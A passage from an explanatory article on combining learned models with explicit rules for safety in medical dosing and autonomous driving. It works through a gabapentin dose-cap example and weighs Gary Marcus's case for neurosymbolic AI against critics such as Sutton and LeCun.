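# Combining learned models with explicit rules for safety in medicine and autonomous driving

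## What is a hybrid of learning and explicit knowledge?

In artificial intelligence, a hybrid system is a program that combines a learned model with explicit knowledge. A learned model, usually a neural network, learns its behaviour from data. Explicit knowledge is facts, rules or equations that people can read and a program can apply directly. When that knowledge is symbolic, as in logic or program code, researchers also call the combination neurosymbolic. Hybrids matter in practice because software now advises doctors on prescriptions and drives cars, and critics of pure learning, most prominently the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, hold that a system that only learns from data is not reliable enough for either job.

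### Learning from examples, following statements

Suppose a hospital wants software that proposes drug doses. To train a model, its engineers collect past cases that pair a patient's record (age, weight, diagnoses, blood tests) with the dose a doctor chose. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to add knowledge to learning, describes the general task as approximating an unknown mapping from inputs to outputs. The engineers pick a family of functions, and a learning algorithm searches it for one that fits the data. In a neural network, the algorithm adjusts many numerical weights until the predicted doses are close to the recorded ones. The engineers don't give the network a rule that weak kidneys call for smaller doses, but the weights come to reflect this pattern if it appears often enough in the records.

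A rule-based program needs no past cases, because someone writes down what it should do. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based software for clinicians as guideline logic turned into fixed alerts, typically triggered when kidney function crosses a threshold. Zuyderland Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital, has run such a program since 2016. According to *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients*, the program checks every inpatient's age, laboratory values and medication each day.

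Such rules are made of symbols. A symbol is a token, such as "dose" or "kidney function", that stands for something and that a program can handle by fixed operations. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus describes a pattern found in all ordinary code: if X is greater than Y, do P; otherwise, do Q. X and Y are variables, and the instruction applies whatever their values. The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez makes the same point about logical rules in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025): a general rule applies to every value of its variable, including values that no data set contains.

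Each approach is good at things the other does badly. Marcus's examples are speech recognition, which nobody would now attempt with hand-written rules, and a web browser, which nobody would build by training on logs of keystrokes and screen images. Learned models cope well with inputs too varied to describe, but they are weak in out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in some relevant way. Marcus cites image classifiers from 2018 that mistook a school bus in an odd position for a snowplow. Rules hold far outside anyone's experience, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down, and they can be wrong. d'Avila Garcez accepts that a rule may need revising when data contradict it.

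### A dose cap, with numbers

Doctors prescribe gabapentin, for example, for epilepsy and for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. The kidneys remove it from the blood, so a dose that suits a healthy adult can build up in someone whose kidneys work poorly. A US drug label, St. Mary's Medical Park Pharmacy's *Gabapentin capsules, for oral use* (2025), therefore ties the daily dose to creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function in millilitres per minute. The daily dose range goes up to 3,600 mg at a clearance of 60 or above, 1,400 mg from 30 to 59, 700 mg from 15 to 29, and 300 mg at 15.

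Take the top of each range as a cap, and the rule fits in a few lines of code. The program works out the clearance, looks up the cap, and replaces any larger dose with the cap. Since clearance is hard to measure in outpatients, the label supplies an equation that estimates it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

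Even this short text needs work before a program can use it. The label's middle rows read "greater than 30 to 59" and "greater than 15 to 29", so a clearance of exactly 30 belongs to neither. A pharmacist would hardly notice the gap, but a programmer has to decide which row should cover it.

The patients below are fictitious, and so are the model's proposals. The caps are the label's.

| What goes wrong | Clearance in the program (mL/min) | True clearance (mL/min) | Model proposes (mg/day) | Cap applied (mg/day) | Dose ordered (mg/day) |
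|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model errs | 24 | 24 | 1,800 | 700 | 700 |
| The rule is missing | 25 | 25 | 900 | none | 900 |
| The kidney reading is wrong | 65 | 40 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

The patient in the top row is an 80-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.6. The equation gives a clearance of 24. The model, trained mostly on younger people, recommends 1,800 mg a day, a normal dose for nerve pain after shingles, and the cap reduces it to 700 mg.

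Learned models have recently made dosing errors of this size. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys, between July and September 2025. The answers agreed with the medical literature 63% of the time on average, from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. When the same person repeated the same question, the daily dose varied by as much as 1,000%, which makes the highest answer eleven times the lowest. Newer models have since replaced these, and the cases were hard enough that experts often give a range. A cap would still have limited the harm from doses that were too high, though not from doses that were too low.

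The cap can also cause harm. If the woman has epilepsy and already takes 1,800 mg, cutting her dose to 700 mg immediately follows the label's kidney table but violates its instruction to spread any reduction over at least a week. Sudden withdrawal can cause seizures.

In the middle row, the patient is a ten-year-old with epilepsy who weighs 30 kg. The model's 900 mg comes to 30 mg per kilogram, well within the label's range for that age. But the child's kidneys work poorly, and the label's kidney table starts at age twelve because nobody has studied gabapentin capsules in younger children with impaired kidneys. The program finds no line that applies and allows the dose. A careful programmer would add a rule that makes the program stop and call a pharmacist whenever no line applies, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

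The bottom row shows a case where the rule fails. Another woman of 80, also 55 kg, has lost much of her muscle after months in bed. Less muscle makes less creatinine, so her blood test shows a reassuring 0.6 and the equation estimates her kidney clearance at 65, when it is actually 40. The program therefore applies a cap of 3,600 mg instead of 1,400 mg and allows a dose of 1,800 mg, even though the code has no bug and the rule is medically sound.

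*Simple Bedside Muscle‐Related Indicators Improve the Identification of Reduced Kidney Function* (Morishita, Sada and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this among 98 hospital patients aged 60 and over in Japan. Estimates based on cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, put 41 of them below 45 on a closely related scale of kidney function. The usual creatinine estimate missed 18 of the 41. The sample is small and cystatin C also gives only an estimate, but a miss rate of 44% is hard to attribute to noise.

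Creatinine can also mislead by rising late. *Integrating Novel Biomarkers into Clinical Practice* explains that it often rises only after the kidneys have lost much of their function. One of Hambrick and colleagues' test patients is a 25-year-old woman, weighing 60 kg, who has passed no urine for a day while her creatinine doubled to 3.0. The label's equation gives her a clearance of 27 mL/min, when her true clearance must be close to zero. The label restricts the equation to patients with stable kidney function, and a program would need that restriction as a rule too.

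### Connecting rules to the world

The bottom row reflects the problem of symbol grounding, which is how to link a term in a rule to what the sensors or records show. "Clearance below 60" is a precise condition, but judging whether this patient meets it depends on a blood test, an equation and the muscle in her legs. Similarly, applying a rule about "a school bus with active signals" depends on a camera and a classifier.

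In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything in themselves, when a program only relates them to other symbols. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad raised the problem only for symbolic AI and proposed a hybrid as the solution, in which a learning network connects symbols to the world. Engineers can leave the question of intrinsic meaning open, but they need this connection to be right often enough. In a hybrid, a learned model commonly provides it, so the connection has a learned model's weaknesses.

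### Hard and soft constraints

The dose cap is a safety constraint, a stated condition that a system's output or behaviour must meet. Such a constraint is soft if breaking it only costs the model something during training. A soft version of the cap adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = (proposed dose − recorded dose)² + λ × max(0, proposed dose − cap)

The number λ sets how heavily an overdose counts. Raising it makes violations rarer, but once training ends nothing checks the dose for the next patient. A hard constraint acts every time:

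dose ordered = min(proposed dose, cap)

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *HardNet++*, noting that penalizing violations during training does not guarantee that a network will satisfy the constraint in use. Capping a single number is trivial, but enforcing many interlocking constraints requires correcting the output repeatedly. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reports that these corrections can account for most of the computation when the network runs.

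Putting a rule into a chatbot's instructions does not guarantee that the chatbot will follow it. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4 model a hospital's complete protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a new kidney. The model followed the protocol in 72.9% of 288 simulated cases, and 13.9% of its answers contained a potentially harmful error. Stricter instructions raised adherence to 91.7% and cut these errors to 1.0%, or three cases, all near the protocol's cut-offs. In two of them, the model reduced a dose when the protocol required withholding it. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, which is old, but the protocol is a table of percentages and thresholds that a short conventional program would apply identically every time.

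A hard constraint guarantees the output only relative to the reading. In the frail patient's case, the program always enforced her cap, but the cap was wrong.

### Where the knowledge goes in

Explicit knowledge can enter a learned system at four places. In the dosing example, engineers could:

- put it into the data and representation, for instance by giving the model each patient's clearance band as an input;
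- put it into the training objective, as the penalty above does;
- apply it to the output, so that the model's final step cannot produce a dose above the cap;
- leave the model alone and add a safety monitor, a separate component that checks each order while the system runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

How each of these works, and what each costs, is a subject of its own.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) compares hybrid designs on four scales. Reasoning ranges from implicit pattern-matching to formal logic. Assurances range from a network trained without stated requirements to one whose architecture guarantees that requirements are met. Interfacing describes how far people and the system share a readable representation, and Learning describes how far behaviour comes from data, written knowledge or both. The two parts of the dosing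 program differ on these scales. The model learns from data alone and its proposals are opaque, while the cap is strict and anyone can read it. The program's reasoning amounts to one comparison. The scales are qualitative so far, and Chiatti and colleagues say that practical use will require formal definitions and metrics.

Industrial products usually surround their learned components with hand-written "glue code" that carries domain knowledge, and the RAIL paper counts these products as implicitly neurosymbolic. d'Avila Garcez, one of its contributors, uses a narrower definition in his own article. He distinguishes hybrid systems, which have separate neural and symbolic components, from integration, which builds the reasoning into the network itself. Running a network as Python code does not make it neurosymbolic in his sense. Under the broader definition, much of the AI in hospitals and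 cars is already hybrid, so asking whether hybrids are safer tells us little. It is more useful to ask which rules a system contains, where they act, and what happens when they and the learned part disagree.

In driving, the usual contrast is between modular and end-to-end systems. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a modular system as one that divides the work into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception passes labelled objects to planning, so a rule about pedestrians can use those labels. An end-to-end system is one learned model, trained as a whole, that turns raw input such as camera images directly into actions, and it may contain no such labels. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the term to include systems with structured intermediate representations, provided that training optimises the whole system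 for the final driving output. Engineers can put a monitor behind an end-to-end model too, so calling a system end-to-end does not settle whether the car is a hybrid.

### Why medicine and driving belong together, and where they part

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats medicine and autonomous driving as high-risk domains because failures in either can injure or kill. Since this harm is irreversible, developers cannot follow the usual software practice of releasing a product and fixing it after users complain. Most prescriptions and journeys are routine, so the danger lies in rare cases that barely appear in the training data. Human professionals used to handle these cases, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that replacing people with AI removes the qualified person who could respond safely. Patients seem to sense this problem.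 *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) likens their doubts about AI treatment advice to people's doubts about self-driving cars in unexpected situations.

Medicine and driving both had written rules long before they had AI. Traffic codes, drug labels and treatment guidelines give engineers explicit knowledge to start from, but they were written for human readers and can leave gaps, such as the row that skips a clearance of 30.

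One difference between driving and medicine is the time available to act. A car may have a second or less to react to a child in the road, so any rule must work without consultation. The tacrolimus protocol of Bizer and colleagues calls for a repeat blood test within 24 to 48 hours of withholding a dose, which leaves time to consult a colleague or a reference book, or to run a second test.

That time allows a professional to stay in the loop. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) contrasts Waymo's driverless cars, where the machine decides and people monitor from a distance, with diagnostic AI that works under a doctor's oversight. This difference is real but easy to overstate. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon argues that such oversight shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In the trials that Ismail and colleagues reviewed, clinicians'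 compliance with the software's advice ranged from 17% to 74%, with alert fatigue and lack of time among the reasons for noncompliance. A doctor who dismisses most alerts will dismiss some correct ones. Some cars also still rely on an attentive driver, and some medical devices give drugs without anyone approving each dose.

Errors also come to light at different speeds in driving and medicine. A collision is obvious at once. Too much gabapentin may cause drowsiness, but this is also a side effect at the doses studied in the shingles trials on the drug's label, where 21% of patients reported it, against 5% on placebo. A nurse who finds an 80-year-old asleep in the afternoon therefore has little reason to suspect the software. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that medicine adopt driving's clear performance standards, test conditions and duty to keep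 records. Records matter most in cases like this one, when nobody at the bedside can tell that anything went wrong.

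## Why does Gary Marcus say that learning alone is not safe enough for hospitals and roads?

Marcus argues that learned models can be unreliable in situations that differ from their training data. He first demonstrated this in 1998 with an example small enough to follow by hand. His later writings apply the same point to language models, radiology and driverless cars.

### A network that could copy only even numbers

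The task was to copy a binary number, so the right answer to 1010 is 1010. Marcus used a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network in which layers of units pass signals forward along weighted connections. It had one input unit and one output unit for each digit. He trained it only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he retells the result with examples like these:

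| Input | In the training data? | Network's typical answer | Correct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | yes | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 | no, but even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1100 | no, but even | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0011 | no, and odd | 0010 | 0011 |
| 1001 | no, and odd | 1000 | 1001 |
| 1111 | no, and odd | 1110 | 1111 |

The network copies even numbers it has never met, but it turns each odd number into the even number below it. The cause lies in how training changes the weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, adjusts each weight in proportion to a product:

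change in weight ∝ error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last input digit was always 0, so the product was 0 for every weight leading out of that unit, and those weights never changed. The correct last output digit was also always 0, so training pushed that output unit towards 0 whatever the other digits were. The other three output units learned to copy, but each output unit has its own incoming weights, so what they learned did not carry over to the fourth. Marcus found that adding or enlarging hidden layers did not help.

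The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a dosing model has an input for liver failure, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and no patient in the training records had liver failure. The weights on that input keep their random starting values, so the dose the model recommends for its first patient with liver failure depends partly on chance.

The network's mistake is defensible because its training data fit both "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" equally well. No number of even examples could show which rule Marcus meant. People choose the first because they assume that all the digits work alike, and an engineer can build that assumption into a network by making every position share the same weights. Such a network would copy odd numbers correctly after seeing only even ones. Convolutional networks share weights in this way for images, and Marcus praises convolution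 as built-in knowledge. He also concedes that engineers could patch this problem in many ways. The experiment therefore shows that something besides the data has to determine how a network handles unseen cases, but it doesn't show that this has to be a written rule.

### The four requirements of 2020

*The Next Decade in AI* discusses what a system would need to be robust, meaning that people could count on it across a wide range of problems as they would count on an ordinary adult. Marcus contrasts this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which handles many cases but fails on others that look much the same. His examples came from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When he described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three more arrive, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Current models do such sums easily, but the example illustrates the lack of robustness he saw.

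Marcus's first requirement is a hybrid architecture. Ordinary code applies rules to variables, which he calls symbol manipulation. These rules need no training examples, but they do not tell a system how to learn, so he wants to combine them with a learning method such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

The second requirement is a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the size of the bottle or the drink inside. Such facts are hard to collect from text because people rarely write down what their readers already know. Marcus expects a system to learn most of this knowledge but wants it to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.

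Reasoning comes third because knowledge is useful only if a system can draw conclusions from it. Marcus's best example is CYC, a knowledge base that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. It could make subtle inferences about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and intended, but only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. CYC took thousands of person-years, and Marcus admits that the payoff "has not been compelling".

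Finally, he asks for cognitive models, which are running records of the things in a situation, their properties and how these change. A system with such a record would have tracked the number of frogs as it went from six to four to seven. Marcus also cites learned systems that reached superhuman performance at the video game Breakout without any explicit record of the paddle or the ball. Their performance fell drastically when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

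Marcus says hybrid architectures are necessary for robust intelligence but not sufficient. He also says the symbol-grounding problem, connecting abstract knowledge to specific situations efficiently and at scale, is essentially unsolved. That is a large concession, because his paper is about AI that people can trust on the road and in hospitals.

### High stakes and endless exceptions

At a 2017 seminar, Marcus said that 80% accuracy might be good enough for advertising but not for medical diagnosis or driving (MIT IDE, *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*, 2017). In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he argues that how reliable a system must be depends on how much harm its errors can do. His phone once found an old photograph of a rabbit that he had never labelled. Such software also misses some rabbits and sometimes confuses his two children's baby photos, but those errors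 hurt nobody, while a single error in radiology or driving can kill someone.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. He added that the software sometimes misread dirt on an image and made little use of the written patient history. The first point is the weaker one, because whether hospitals still employ radiologists depends on much besides the software's accuracy. Neglecting the patient history was a real danger, but it reflected what engineers had fed into those systems, and a learned model can take in text as well as images.

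Marcus describes a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that came upon a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the street. The car recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, nor the sign, which was out of its usual place, and the human driver had to take over. Marcus attributes the failure to how much the scene differed from the training data. He is probably right, but a rule to stop at stop signs would not have helped, because the car did not recognise the sign. A more general rule to brake for any solid object ahead might have worked if another sensor had detected one.

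In his 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus discusses edge cases, unusual circumstances that often confound learned models. He argues that more complicated domains have more of them, and that nobody can list them all. When he wrote it, California had just allowed two companies to run driverless cars across San Francisco around the clock. Within a week, one car got stuck in concrete and another ten stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. The first incident fits his argument well, but the second is a weaker example because a lost connection is a foreseeable fault that engineers usually handle with a backup.

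Marcus quotes a 2016 interview in which he imagined a car meeting a parade. A person with little experience of parades can still reason that there are many people in the road and that it is best to stop and wait. In a system that met his four requirements, a learned model would detect the people, a cognitive model would record that they fill the street, general knowledge would suggest that they will move on, and reasoning would lead to the decision to wait. He expects the same trouble with edge cases in medicine, including from "automated doctors".

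### The argument in numbered steps

Marcus never sets out his case as a formal argument. Put together from these texts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned model is reliable only in cases that resemble its training data.
2. Roads and hospitals keep producing cases that do not, and nobody can list them in advance.
3. An error there can kill, so unpredictable failures are unacceptable.
4. Symbolic rules apply to new cases as well as old ones, and no other known mechanism does this reliably.
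5. People can inspect and verify symbolic rules far more easily than they can a learned model.
6. Therefore, AI for roads and hospitals must combine learning with symbolic knowledge.

Step 1, on resemblance to the training data, is true of the network that copied even numbers. It is weaker as a general law because "resemble" has no fixed measure, so after any failure a critic can say that the case was too different. Marcus is more careful in 2020 than in some of his later essays. He attributes the problem to "neural networks of certain sorts" and notes that the outcome depends on how the designer represents the problem. A model trained on far more data will also meet fewer unfamiliar cases. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's case for computation over human knowledge implies that larger models would overturn this premise, but whether they have is a separate dispute.

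Few people would deny step 2, that surprises never end, but the total risk from them can still be small. The risk they add to a journey is the chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation multiplied by the chance that the car then causes harm. If, to use invented figures, one journey in 1,000 included a surprise and the car caused harm in one of every 100 surprises, the added risk would be one in 100,000 journeys. Marcus's essay describes incidents but doesn't give the rates needed to judge whether this risk is too high. He also concedes that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, so some edge cases do become ordinary ones.

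Human drivers and doctors also fail the standard in step 3, because a single error of theirs can kill too. It would be fairer to compare the system with whatever would otherwise do the job. Marcus's concern about unpredictability would still apply, because a hospital can plan around software that is known to fail on children, but hardly around software that fails on one patient and not on a nearly identical one. Even so, high stakes alone do not show that the system needs symbols. Human supervision is another possible response, and Marcus ends his 2023 essay by approving of the crew on a Boeing 747 that flies mostly on autopilot.

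The claim in step 4 that no other mechanism works is an inference from what researchers had found so far. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Marcus after a debate in 2019 that he expected neural networks to achieve something like symbolic computation by different means. Marcus answered that one would have to look inside such a network, and that if its parts corresponded to variables and operations, he would count that as a victory for both symbols and neural networks. This reply makes his position hard to refute, since a successful neural network might always contain undiscovered symbols. Such symbols would also lack much of the practical benefit of explicit rules, because doctors and regulators cannot inspect a rule that nobody has found.

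On verification (step 5), Marcus pointed out in 2022 that symbols suit formal methods better than neural networks do, and that chip designers routinely use such methods. But engineers may not need to put symbols inside a model to verify what it does. The abstract of a June 2026 PLDI keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, describes frameworks that certify safety properties of learned systems in areas including autonomous driving. These frameworks are meant to give stronger guarantees than ordinary testing. Somebody still has to state precisely which property to certify, so explicit knowledge remains necessary, though perhaps only in the specification.

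### How far do symbols extrapolate?

Marcus calls symbols "a principled mechanism for extrapolation" because a program applies them whether or not a case resembles known examples. In 2020 he added in parentheses that this holds if one ignores bugs and errors in the programmer's logic. That condition matters a great deal for safety. A function for adding numbers works for all numbers because mathematicians have settled what addition is, but nobody has settled in the same way what dose is safe for every patient or what a car should do at every junction.

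A symbolic rule therefore carries its author's mistakes to new cases along with the author's insights. The equation that overestimated the frail patient's kidney function could be applied to a case its developers did not have in mind, but it gave a dangerous answer. The copying network also failed by applying something like a rule, that the last digit is 0, beyond the cases that supported it. The advantage of the written equation is that a pharmacist can read it, find the assumption about muscle and add an exception.

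Marcus would handle unforeseen cases by storing general principles and letting the system derive the special cases. In 2017, he proposed a set of logical axioms about containers with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Noah Frazier-Logue. The axioms cover objects, space, liquids and openings. They improve on a list of known kettles because a robot could perhaps work out from them how to use a kettle with a hidden spout, even though none of them is specifically about teapots.

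The people who write the axioms must still foresee their limits. One axiom, in Marcus's simplified wording, is that no object can be part of another. This simplification is harmless for teapots but false in a hospital or on a road, since a heart is part of a body and a wheel is part of a car. General principles require foresight too, and each one, right or wrong, affects more cases than a specific rule would. Marcus recognises part of the difficulty when he says that rules and exceptions must coexist, as with birds that fly and penguins that don't. Safety engineers have the harder task of finding such exceptions before the system encounters them.

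### Two claims that can come apart

Marcus's numbered argument contains two claims. The capability claim is that a system needs symbolic models of the world to act well in unfamiliar situations. The assurance claim is that a system, however capable, needs explicit constraints to keep it safe and to show others that it is safe.

The assurance claim could be true even if the capability claim is false. If a purely learned model handled unusual patients better than any doctor, a hospital might still want a hard dose cap, because even an excellent model can make a rare mistake and an inspector can check the cap. The cap only compares two numbers, so it needs no model of the world.

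Even if only a car with symbolic models of people and objects can deal sensibly with a parade, that car might earn public trust through a long record of safe driving, without anyone writing explicit constraints for it. Societies license human drivers in a similar way, using a test and a driving record rather than inspecting their reasoning. A car with an excellent model of the world could still run a red light if its goals favoured speed.

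The capability and assurance claims need different evidence. A learned model that copes well with new situations weakens the capability claim but barely affects the assurance claim. If a safety monitor prevents accidents, that supports the assurance claim but is little evidence either way on whether intelligence requires symbols.

Marcus has made both claims for years, usually without separating them. The 2020 paper is mainly about capability, but he had already raised assurance at the 2017 seminar, where he said that machine learning is "hard to debug, revise, and verify". *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), which he wrote with the computer scientist Vaishak Belle, makes both claims. On assurance, Belle and Marcus note that neural networks compute probabilities over possible outcomes and so may predict one that violates a constraint, "a serious concern in safety-critical applications".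 On capability, they argue that reliable answers about objects require world models, which neurosymbolic methods can provide. They also warn that soft constraints may not hold after training and that a network may learn properties other than the intended ones. They reject the idea that neurosymbolic AI is a magic solution for trustworthiness.

Marcus again mixed claims about capability and assurance when Will Wilson, the head of the software company Antithesis, interviewed him on 24 April 2026 at Bug Bash, a conference about reliable software. According to *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (Antithesis, 2026), his capability claims were that pure language models will not reach general intelligence without symbolic techniques, and that the further breakthroughs, including better world models, will take at least a decade. In his newsletter post *The illusion of Generative AI, the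 insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling* (2026), Marcus says the interview also explains why software verification is "more important than ever in the LLM era". This assurance claim does not depend on his forecasts, because somebody has to check more code as language models write more of it.

The blogger muratbuffalo, who attended, reports in *BugBash'26* (2026) that Marcus said world models require a neurosymbolic system, but such a system does not automatically have one. It also needs ontologies, which are explicit schemes of what kinds of things exist and how they relate. The blogger objects that Marcus relabels recent advances as neurosymbolic. This would make the capability claim harder to test, but explicit rules such as a dose cap or a speed limit do not depend on the label.

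### How Davis and d'Avila Garcez differ from Marcus

Davis and Marcus often write together and differ largely in emphasis. Marcus tends to argue from psychology. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could recognise a pattern such as "la ta ta" in new syllables, which he takes as evidence that the mind uses variables. Davis, who was first author on the container axioms, puts more weight on writing out common sense in logic. In their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), they propose starting with frameworks for time, space, causality, objects and people, and adding a human-inspired learning system last.

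The book also recommends redundancy and specified tolerances, two old engineering practices that are directly relevant to assurance. Neither requires a symbolic theory of the mind, and engineers can apply both to a purely learned system. For the ten cars that lost their connection in San Francisco, redundancy looks more useful than a cognitive model.

Davis and Marcus argued in 2023 that giving a language model access to mathematical software would not be enough to make it reliable. Belle and Marcus summarise the reason as being that the model must still translate the problem correctly into a calculation and use the tool properly. Models have improved since, but they still have to do both. For example, if a model enters the wrong weight for a patient, even an exact calculator will give the wrong dose.

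d'Avila Garcez departs further from Marcus, because he wants to obtain many of the rules from the network itself. His neurosymbolic cycle has four stages: train a network for a while, extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, reason formally about that description, and put the consolidated knowledge back into a more compact network before training again. Marcus also expects systems to learn most of their knowledge, but he wants them to start with substantial built-in frameworks. In d'Avila Garcez's scheme, experts may supply initial rules, but the cycle can also start without any.

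Marcus illustrates the benefit of extracting explicit rules with the relation "greater than", which a network might learn from pictures of block towers. If someone extracts the general rule that X exceeds Z whenever X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z, it applies to towers of any height and to numbers. He also argues that reasoning with such rules avoids the numerical errors that build up in a network, since a program can chain exact rules through any number of steps. The chaining adds no such errors, but the rules themselves can be wrong in some cases. If each of twenty rules holds in 99% of cases and their errors are independent, all twenty hold together in only about 82%.

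Another difficulty is that extracted rules can have high fidelity, meaning they closely match the network, and still be wrong. d'Avila Garcez says that extraction aims to make sense of the network, not to represent the real world, and that repeating the cycle offers "no guarantees" of getting closer to reality. A perfect extraction from Marcus's copying network would yield the rule "the last digit is always 0", which would have 100% fidelity but be wrong for every odd number.

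Extraction would still have been useful, because a person could then read the mistake and correct it before anyone used the network. This helps people check a network more than it improves what the network can do, and d'Avila Garcez lists safety "via verifiable descriptions of network modules" among the goals of the field. He describes extracting knowledge from networks as large as today's language models as daunting, if not impossible, and proposes working on small parts of a network while it is still in training.

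## Have larger learned models refuted the argument?

Larger learned models have partly refuted the argument. They can now work out the rules of small worlds without being given them, and as late as 2022 Marcus doubted that such systems could do this reliably. This weakens his capability claim, but it weakens the assurance claim much less, because a high score on puzzles is poor evidence of how often a system will break a rule that matters.

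### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat the alternatives by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding its successes), attributes this to the falling price of computing. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and programs that can use more of it overtake those that experts improved by hand.

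Sutton's clearest case is chess. Most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the methods that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that designers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry and build in only methods that can discover them, because the world's complexity is endless.

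This contradicts Marcus's 2020 proposal on almost every point, and it is persuasive in medicine. In the dosing example, the cap for the frail patient was wrong because the equation does not account for muscle loss. A model trained on enough records of bedridden patients might learn to give less weight to a low creatinine reading in such a patient, without anyone having to foresee the problem. On this view, hand-written rules preserve current understanding, including its mistakes, while a learned model keeps correcting its errors as it gets more data and computation.

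Marcus replies that Sutton's examples come from closed domains. That is true of chess and Go, where the rules never change and each game ends in a clear result, so a program can generate unlimited practice games. It is less true of speech and vision, because accents and street scenes vary without limit. Marcus also leaves speech recognition to learned models.

Chess is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to do without symbols, because a search program applies the explicit rules of chess, exactly, to millions of positions. Sutton contrasts computation with human expertise, not learning with symbols, so he could be right even if symbols remain useful.

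### Can a network learn to manipulate symbols?

In 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agree with Marcus that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but disagree that engineers have to build in the ability.

Browning and LeCun's objection is partly technical. Training works only when a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. The output of a rule such as "if clearance is below 60, use the lower cap" jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. They also fear that a fixed symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They add that researchers have built hybrids since the 1980s, often with worse results than neural networks.

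Browning and LeCun also point to history. In the 1960s, critics declared neural networks stuck because they could not compute non-linear functions, and again later because they needed too much hand-labelled data. Researchers solved both problems, so Browning and LeCun advise people not to mistake temporary obstacles for permanent limits.

Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, answers by distinguishing how a system came about from how it works: "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He allows three possibilities: a system can have symbol manipulation from the start, as programming languages do; it can start without it but be able to acquire it from suitable training; or it can be unable to acquire all of it, whatever the training. He placed the deep learning systems of 2022 in the last group, noting that Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, still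 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He compared the history of progress in deep learning to start-up valuations, which rise for a time and then stop.

Marcus has the stronger argument about the word. A network that has learned to carry digits correctly is carrying digits, regardless of how it learned to. But the origin of the symbols matters to engineers, because if training produces them, engineers don't have to write them down but can't be sure of finding them. Marcus's placement of deep learning in the last group was also a factual judgement, which later systems could prove wrong.

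By then, individual failures were no longer reliable evidence for the argument. Scott Alexander observed in his Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later models. Marcus conceded that models had probably become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but maintained that the underlying problem remained. To support that claim without just moving on to the next failure, somebody needed a test that a model could not pass by having seen the examples.

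### A game without instructions

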